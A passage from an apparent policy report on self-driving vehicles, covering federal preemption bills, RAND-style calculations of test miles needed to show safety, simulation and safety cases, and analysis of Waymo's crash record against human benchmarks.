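| Zoox exemption | Granted July 30 | Lasts two years |

The truck provisions could return in 2027. Democrats will control the House from January, and Rick Larsen, who is in line to lead the transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act, which he helped to write. Davis, whose group campaigns for changes in transport spending, wants the committee to discard it. Even if Congress enacted the truck framework in mid-2027, the Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard, so it might not exist until 2029.

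### The dispute over preemption

A truck driving from Los Angeles to Dallas passes through California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. Of the four, only California requires a million test miles before the truck may run without a driver. Manufacturers argue that differences like this slow them down without making anyone safer. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, told Congress in January 2026 that the country needs national standards to lead the world in the technology. NHTSA also wants a single standard to replace what it calls a "patchwork".

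Opponents reply that Congress would remove state rules before a federal test exists to replace them. The draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would bar states and cities from regulating a vehicle whose manufacturer has a safety case on file with NHTSA, though they might keep some rules for vehicles already in use. Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases, and Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft did not require companies to submit them routinely. Other critics wanted companies to report more data, and unions also opposed the bill.

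Waymo's trouble in freeway work zones supports the opponents, because California's restriction, not the federal recall, ended the company's freeway rides. A law removing the state's power to restrict a permit would have left the matter to NHTSA. The draft's wording on vehicles in use might have preserved that power, but a company could have challenged it in court.

The manufacturers' complaint is weaker for robotaxis than for trucks, since a robotaxi seldom leaves its own metropolitan area. Most of the 25 deployment states require little beyond insurance and the ability to obey traffic law, so preemption would change little there. It would matter most in California, which could lose its permit stages, and in places such as New York and Massachusetts, which could lose the power to keep driverless cars out. The second effect matters more for a forecast, because the places that now allow only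 testing have 17 percent of the country's population, and one act of Congress could open all of them.

The truck bill would do much less, despite what some of its critics and supporters have written. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) warned that it would block states from setting safety standards for self-driving trucks and buses. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) welcomed it as Congress removing obstacles for the industry.

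Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a law firm's analysis, finds the preemption narrow. Federal officials can already override a state truck safety rule that goes further than the federal one if it has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce, though they have seldom done so. The bill would only make clear that this power covers self-driving trucks. Officials would have to hold a proceeding on each state rule, and a trucking company could not sue to start one. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a 2025 bill, called for outright federal preemption for Level 4 and 5 trucks, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped*.

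California's million-mile requirement would be an obvious target, and federal officials would probably argue that it burdens interstate commerce. They used the same power in 2018 against California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. But the court deferred to the agency's reading of the statute, and the Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference, so a new case would be harder for the agency to win.

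The bill would also add restrictions that many states lack. It would require a person aboard any self-driving vehicle that mainly carries children or carries hazardous materials requiring warning placards. Remote staff would have to work in the United States and hold a license for commercial vehicles. In return, a driverless truck that stops on a highway could use flashing beacons on its cab. Current federal rules require warning devices on the road behind a stopped truck, and a truck with nobody aboard can't place them.

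## Working out how many test miles would show safety

American regulators have no test of how well a driverless car drives. An obvious substitute is to let the cars drive a long way and count the people they kill or injure. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how many miles that would take. For deaths, it would take hundreds of millions to billions of miles, depending on what the testing has to show.

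### The sum for a perfect record

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. The chance of a death in any one mile was therefore F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of a mile without one was R = 1 − F = 0.9999999891. The chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers. The farther it goes, the less likely it is to have killed nobody. Once that chance has fallen to 5%, a clean record is strong evidence that the fleet is less deadly than that. Statisticians call this 95% confidence (C = 0.95). Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C gives the distance, where ln is the natural logarithm:

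n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Together they would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

Dividing 3 by the rate, F, gives nearly the same number of miles, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, when F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. The fleet must therefore drive far enough that human drivers would have caused three deaths on average over the same distance. When the average is three, the chance of seeing no deaths is only about 1 in 20.

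The number of miles needed depends heavily on the confidence level. The fleet needs about 422 million miles at 99% confidence but only 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. 95% confidence means that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would do so well only 5% of the time, though people often misread it as a 95% chance that the cars are safe.

### Records with deaths, and claims to be better

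A large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, and it then needs more miles to support the same claim. The method is to find the average number of deaths, m, at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance. For a record with one death:

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.74

Dividing 4.74 by the human rate gives 435 million miles. For two deaths, m is 6.30 and the distance is 578 million miles. For three, m is 7.75 and the distance is 711 million miles. A company should fix the test distance in advance, because driving until its record passes would give it extra chances to pass by luck.

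These distances are enough to show that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, but measuring its actual death rate takes far more driving. If a fleet has had x deaths, chance makes the count uncertain by about 1.96 × √x either way, at 95% confidence. To reduce that uncertainty to 20% of the count, x must be (1.96 ÷ 0.20)², or 96 deaths. At the human rate, the fleet would have 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive.

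Kalra and Paddock give two figures for showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, and they are easy to confuse. Such a fleet would have 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × (1.645 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.872 × 10⁻⁸))² ≈ 5 billion miles

But a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only a 50% chance of passing this test. Raising that chance to 80% means replacing 1.645 in the formula with 1.645 + 0.842, which gives 11 billion miles. The 11 billion figure is better for planning, since few companies would pay for a test that a fleet this safe would fail half the time.

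Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that these formulas rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. He is right about small numbers. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, fewer than even a perfect car needs. But the 5-billion-mile example involves about 43 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to work. Using his own method, Young concluded that "only millions" of miles are typically needed. With no deaths, that method requires about 2.3 divided by the death rate per mile, or 211 million miles at the American rate of 2013, so the two methods' results are closer than "only millions" suggests.

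The table gives the distances at 95% confidence. The rows for one to three events come from the formula above, and the rest from Kalra and Paddock.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The same, with one event | 435 million | 6.2 million | 2.5 million |
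| The same, with two events | 578 million | 8.2 million | 3.3 million |
| The same, with three events | 711 million | 10.1 million | 4.1 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough. The 100 cars could drive 3.9 million miles in about two months, but they would have to do it without an injury, including any that other drivers cause. By 2015 Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. Human drivers would average one reported injury over that distance, so the record was too short to show whether the cars were better or worse.

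Meeting California's minimum of 50,000 miles for each testing phase proves much less. A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash probably crashes less often than once every 17,000 miles (50,000 ÷ 3). Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. A 50,000-mile test can reveal very bad driving, but a car could pass it and still crash many times as often as a person.

### Objections to the sum

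#### Why only 100 cars?

In December 2025, members of a mailing list on system safety argued about the RAND figures. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400-year calculation "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is correct, and real fleets are already larger than the 100 cars in RAND's example. Waymo had driven 220.6 million rider-only miles by March 2026, a distance that would have taken those 100 cars ten years.

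Strigini (2025), a specialist in software reliability, replied in the same thread that Kalra and Paddock asked whether there was enough evidence to allow mass use, which someone must already have allowed by the time 100,000 cars are on the road. He compared the problem to certifying an airliner. Officials know that most large airliner types have had few accidents, but they must judge whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions.

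Both are right, but the larger fleet puts more people at risk while it gathers the evidence. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, the 100 test cars would cause about one death every two years, and Jones's fleet about 14 a year.

Outsiders also need to know how far a fleet has driven to do this calculation. Only a few operators release that figure, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

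#### Evidence from before the road test

The RAND formula leaves out anything known about the car before it is driven. Strigini objects that no company develops a car without learning something about it first. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, shows how this earlier evidence changes the number of test miles needed to show safety.

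The assessor starts with a degree of belief that the car has met a strict goal, such as being 100 times safer than human drivers. If the car has not met it, the assessor assumes the worst case, that the car is about as deadly as a human driver. Each mile without a death then strengthens the belief that the car has met the goal.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure at the start, which is odds of 9 to 1. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19 ÷ 9:

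n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.0109 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

An assessor who starts out only 10% sure that the vehicles are safe needs 476 million test miles, while one who starts out 50% sure needs 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure.

A company may have good reason for a high starting belief, such as a simple backup system that can stop the car and that engineers have thoroughly checked. But a regulator doesn't have to share that belief, so the two could reach opposite conclusions from the same 100 million miles. Deaths also remove the advantage of a high starting belief. After 43 deaths, the assessor who began 90% sure would need 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers.

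Strigini and Bev Littlewood applied this idea to aircraft in 1993, arguing that test flights add almost nothing to the confidence engineers can have that an aircraft's accident rate is extremely low. Ladkin (2025), another member of the mailing list, complained that Kalra and Paddock had not cited this work, but he defended their calculations when Phil Koopman called their paper "dated".

#### New software and new roads

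The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 involved three software versions, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any change to the equipment, software or service area can make past results a poorer guide to future safety.

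Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new driving a change might require. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the company wants to move it to another:

- If the assessor is certain that the car will be no more dangerous there, it needs no new miles.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

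The same figures apply to a new version of the software. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor has less reason to trust the car in the new city than in the first. So after a major change, it would be reasonable to count some of a company's old miles, but not all of them.

#### Which human drivers?

The rate of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. It also includes drunk drivers and cars without modern safety features. Koopman thinks it unfair to compare this average with the rate for new robotaxis driving slowly on good roads.

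A stricter benchmark requires a longer test. If the comparable human rate were 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death. Young found that a fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles because Swedish roads are so safe. The benchmark can also change during the test. The American rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer.

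Kalra and Paddock used the overall rate because self-driving cars might one day replace all kinds of driving. That makes sense for a national forecast, but an insurer pricing a robotaxi fleet in Phoenix would do better to use the rate for ordinary cars on the same streets.

### Disengagement counts

Disengagements happen much more often than deaths, so it takes fewer test miles to collect data on them, but using them to compare companies' safety can be misleading. Companies testing in California had to report them until 2026. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will probably report fewer than one that tests downtown, even if its software is worse. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that California never intended the reports for comparing companies. According to the California DMV, the reports also left out driving under deployment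 permits, so a company's most advanced service could be missing from its figures.

Disengagement counts don't measure danger reliably, even within one company. A safety driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable, which adds a disengagement without any danger. If neither the driver nor the software notices a real danger and nothing happens, the count stays the same. Zhao and colleagues add that safety drivers may pay less attention as the software improves. A falling count can therefore mean better software, less alert drivers or both.

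A long decline in disengagements doesn't show that the newest software is safe, because any update can make the car worse. Rewarding companies for a low count also encourages them to reduce disengagements instead of risk. Zhao and colleagues still consider the trend useful for planning future tests, where a mistake wastes time and money but doesn't put an unsafe car into service.

### Closed courses and simulation

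Before Waymo offered driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco, it used closed courses to stage urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes these tests as one of several methods the company used to decide whether the cars were ready.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues designed a driving test that outsiders could give to any self-driving car. They first tried it in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. The test covered 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic, and most skills had easier and harder cases. They ran each case three times, and one collision was enough to fail a skill.

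Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but when pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of cases. A tester who tried only the crosswalk would have missed the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with the supervised Full Self-Driving feature on a track, where low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but ten passes can prove little. By the RAND formula, if the cases were a random sample, a system that failed 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all ten. They presented the track test only as a demonstration of the method.

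Adding more scenarios helps, but nobody knows how many are enough. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note that a car can pass every scenario on a list and still have an unknown risk of crashing on the road. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer either. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Fixing a hundred of those could help less than fixing one that causes a failure every month. Scenario tests can be used to estimate overall risk only if the testers know how often each scenario occurs in real traffic.

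Simulation can cover more miles than any test fleet could. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on roads. But most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so Liu and colleagues made dangerous behavior more common in their simulation and then corrected for it. If simulated drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as real drivers, each crash this causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives the same average crash rate as simulating ordinary traffic, in much less computer time.

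The self-driving software Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. It could also get stuck in a roundabout when another car edged in at a particular angle, a fault its developers fixed. These results don't show how safe commercial robotaxis are, since Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system.

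To keep the test simple, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so the simulation didn't test whether it could recognize them with its own sensors. The same shortcut would have hidden the fault in Uber's software in Tempe, which never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Simulated people also have to behave like real ones. The simulated human drivers crashed at a rate within 3% of the real one in Michigan, but Liu and colleagues say that reproducing human behavior over long periods is still difficult.

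### The safety case

California now requires a safety case, a structured argument that brings all this evidence together. To argue that its car is safe on city streets at night, for example, a company might use track tests to show that the car brakes in time, simulation to show that it copes with unusual traffic, and road miles to show that the track and simulation results predict what happens in practice.

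*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the main standards that companies can use. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning parts, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that can't make out a dark coat at night. UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence for a safety claim.

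Waymo also uses its safety case to make predictions. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), the company sets a target for each kind of hazard, treats the targets as predictions until launch, and then compares them with what happens on the road. Waymo uses a separate process to check whether the evidence is credible. A failed prediction can reveal a weak argument in the safety case before anyone is hurt.

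A safety case can still miss a hazard nobody thought of. A company in Cruise's position could have used plenty of test results to argue that pulling over is the safest thing to do after a collision. That argument would have failed if nobody had considered that a person might be trapped under the car.

Poor records can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that decides whether to step in when the main software proposes a maneuver. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. If the log records only "four errors", an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. They show that even an assessor who tries to be cautious with such a log can be too optimistic.

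Since none of these methods can prove that a car is safe before launch, companies start with small fleets and use each period of safe driving to justify a larger one. Researchers call this "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues, who argue that the practice is inevitable and offer a method for limiting the risk at each stage. A careful company may therefore expand more slowly than its factories and finances would allow.

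### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Waiting for better evidence also does harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves built the model described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) to estimate that harm. They compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

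The model estimates road deaths year by year, with and without self-driving cars. The result depends on how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, whether people drive more, and how safe ordinary cars become. Kalra and Groves ran the model with 500 combinations of these assumptions.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples:

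| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first example, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The early launch saves about half a million more lives because the cars have 20 more years to replace human drivers. Launching early saves more lives in the short term in most of the 500 combinations, and in the long term in all of them. The short-term gains could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, according to the full report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

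The long-term result depends heavily on the assumptions that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and that they improve faster because more of them are on the road. Under those conditions, it is hard to see how waiting could save lives. The model is more useful for showing how many additional deaths a delay might cause than for showing that a delay would cause any.

The main objection is that nobody can tell when a car has become 10% safer. RAND concedes in its article that there is no accepted method. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car with a death rate 10% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. A government that adopted the policy would have to rely on weaker evidence. If it approved a car that was really 10% more dangerous than a human driver, the early launch would cause extra deaths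 until the car improved.

Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and suggested the right threshold probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said he had no influence on the work.

Strigini asks whether it is ethical to move risk from future road users to present ones. A pedestrian killed by an immature self-driving car in its first year does not benefit when a better version saves lives decades later. Koopman objects to judging safety by total deaths alone. He imagines a case where robotaxis cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school crosswalk by a car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this. He would require the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers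 overall and to add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, such as pedestrians.

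## Judging the crash record of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers in the same places, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

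The number of crashes behind each percentage varies widely. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The 95% figure made headlines in September, including Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), but it comes from only three crashes, against an expected 58. With a count that small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

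### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo's own crashes come from the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo makes four adjustments so that the two are comparable:

1. **Roads and vehicles:** It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. **Vehicles instead of crashes:** If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi fleet's record resembles a single driver's, so Waymo counts the vehicles in crashes. Nationally this gives 3.3 per million miles, while counting crashes gives 1.9. Anyone who compares a fleet with the lower number makes it look almost twice as bad as it is.
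3. **Streets:** Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These are often dense areas where people crash more.
4. **Unreported injuries:** NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to make up for them.

The fourth adjustment changes the injury figure the most. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit the cities where its cars operate. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

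Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes also depends heavily on San Francisco, where human drivers have such crashes at more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Without the Bay Area, the reduction would be about 73%.

| Area | Rider-only miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | The same, human benchmark | Waymo's result, injury crashes | IIHS result, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
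|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | Not studied |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

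### Why the insurance institute's figure is lower

The last column comes from the study that IIHS published in July 2026, which covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers also sorted crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and other companies. After they removed duplicates and reports that did not belong, such as those where the automation was off, 736 crashes on public roads remained.

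The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They judged only 22% of the 736 crashes reportable, including 64 with driverless Waymo cars.

This sorting was necessary because companies had to report even very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. NHTSA raised the property-damage threshold for reporting in 2025, so raw crash counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

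The two overall results differ mainly because they count different crashes. Waymo's 82% is for injuries, while the IIHS figure of 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo. The cars seem to avoid harmful crashes better than minor ones. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

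San Francisco is harder to explain. Its crowded streets may produce many minor collisions that even careful driving cannot prevent. Drivers there may report fewer minor crashes to the police than drivers elsewhere, which would make the human crash rate look too low and the robotaxis too dangerous. Waymo's weighting toward busy streets may also raise its benchmark there. An insurer that covers minor damage in a dense city should plan on a figure nearer 35% than 90%.

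The Austin result is weak evidence either way, because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024 and a difference of one or two crashes could have reversed it. Waymo's later record in the city, over 21 million miles, is much better.

The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but both studies rely on mileage that Waymo volunteers and crash reports that Waymo writes.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

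Insurance claims are a partial check, because the other party decides whether to file one. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. It found nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The study was not independent, since Waymo helped write it, NBC Bay Area reported. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in them could be as low as about 70%.

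CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) raised a common objection, that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive beside new cars with modern safety features. When Swiss Re compared Waymo only with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, it found reductions of 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. These newer cars did better than the average car, but Waymo still did much better than they did.

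*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study from the fall of 2026, examines what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which does not require mileage data. It can therefore include every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do. A language model sorted the companies' written accounts of crashes into the categories that NHTSA uses for crashes by human drivers.

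The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The same was true of single-vehicle crashes in most versions of the analysis. The result for turning crashes is less certain because the federal records offer no direct way to check how well the model identified them.

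In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal.

The same study found that the companies' accounts can be misleading. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, which was given only the company's account, classified the automated car as the striking vehicle in just seven of them. Counts of towed vehicles can make minor crashes look serious, because companies often tow a robotaxi that a private owner could have driven home.

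### What is known about deaths

Three people are known to have died in crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. All three cars were empty.

- **San Francisco, January 19, 2025:** A Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. A human driver then hit the stopped traffic from behind. The crash involved seven vehicles and killed one person at the scene, NBC Bay Area reported.
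- **Tempe, September 2025:** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. Another car then struck the rider and reportedly fled, according to Particle News' *Motorcyclist dies after Tempe crash involving Waymo robotaxi*.
- **Dallas, August 7, 2026:** An SUV hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, police said in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Waymo said its car had noticed him from about 150 feet away and had slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour before he struck its side, as reported by Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

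In late August, Westword, a Denver newspaper, described the same three crashes. There may have been a fourth death since then. On November 16, a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and three people went to the hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

Two of the three deaths occurred during the 271.3 million miles, while the Dallas crash came later and outside the five areas. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance at the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths about 43% of the time, so Waymo's record does not show that its cars are less deadly.

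By the same method, a fleet with two deaths would have to drive 578 million miles to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027, if nobody else died in a crash with its cars in those areas. It would get there sooner if its fleet grew. Two deaths in 271 million miles are only enough to rule out a death rate more than about twice the national average. Even this comparison is rough, since the national rate covers all kinds of driving.

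Another vehicle started each of the fatal crashes in Waymo's count. Excluding those deaths would be fair only if the human figures also excluded deaths that a driver involved could not have prevented, and the national rate does not separate them.

Waymo agrees that its cars have driven too few miles to judge their death rate, and it publishes no separate figure for deaths. It points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason for optimism, but they depend on the company's own model of what everyone else would have done.

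### The critics' points

#### Do the cars cause crashes by stopping?

Waymo's smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that involved injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes, so it matters whether the cars brake when they shouldn't.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a light. Only a few cases suggested that the Waymo braked needlessly, including one in which it stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. The review found that Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes,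 but it relied on Waymo's own accounts.

Waymo answers that its totals include every crash in which someone hits one of its stopped cars, whoever is at fault. But the totals leave out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent one of its cars onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

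Waymo excludes crashes that happen around one of its stopped cars without hitting it, because police records also leave out vehicles that were not hit. This keeps the comparison with human drivers consistent, but it would hide a harm if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do. To find out whether they do, researchers would need a count of similar crashes around stopped human drivers.

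#### Do empty cars make the numbers look better?

A crash can injure fewer people when the car is empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explained about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes injured someone. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags go off even in an empty car. Its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the benefit.

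Trips without passengers probably explain some of Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. In one study, crashes with passengers aboard were about 1.56 times as likely to injure someone as driverless crashes overall. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's data, the reduction would fall to about 72%.

#### Is the average driver too easy a standard?

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, as does the national death rate. Waymo says it wants to measure how its cars affect traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average driver is the right comparison for forecasting injuries across a city, but a careful parent deciding whether to send a child by robotaxi would need a stricter benchmark.

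#### What about danger without a crash?

The Waymo that passed a school bus on a remote agent's bad advice hit nobody, so the incident does not count toward the crash rate. The NTSB is investigating several such cases in Austin. Another Waymo there blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

Crash rates are also a poor measure of how cautiously a car was driving. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), and the child had minor injuries. Understanding AI noted that it was drop-off time and that a 15-mile-per-hour school zone began 40 feet away. A cautious person might have been driving more slowly. The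 case counts as one injury crash, just as a collision at a traffic light would if it left someone with a sore neck.

### Where the record is thin

None of the five areas gets much snow, so Waymo's results don't show how safely its cars would drive through a winter in Denver or Detroit. The results also leave out freeways, which Waymo plans to report on separately once it has enough miles. Its pause in November 2026 will delay that report.

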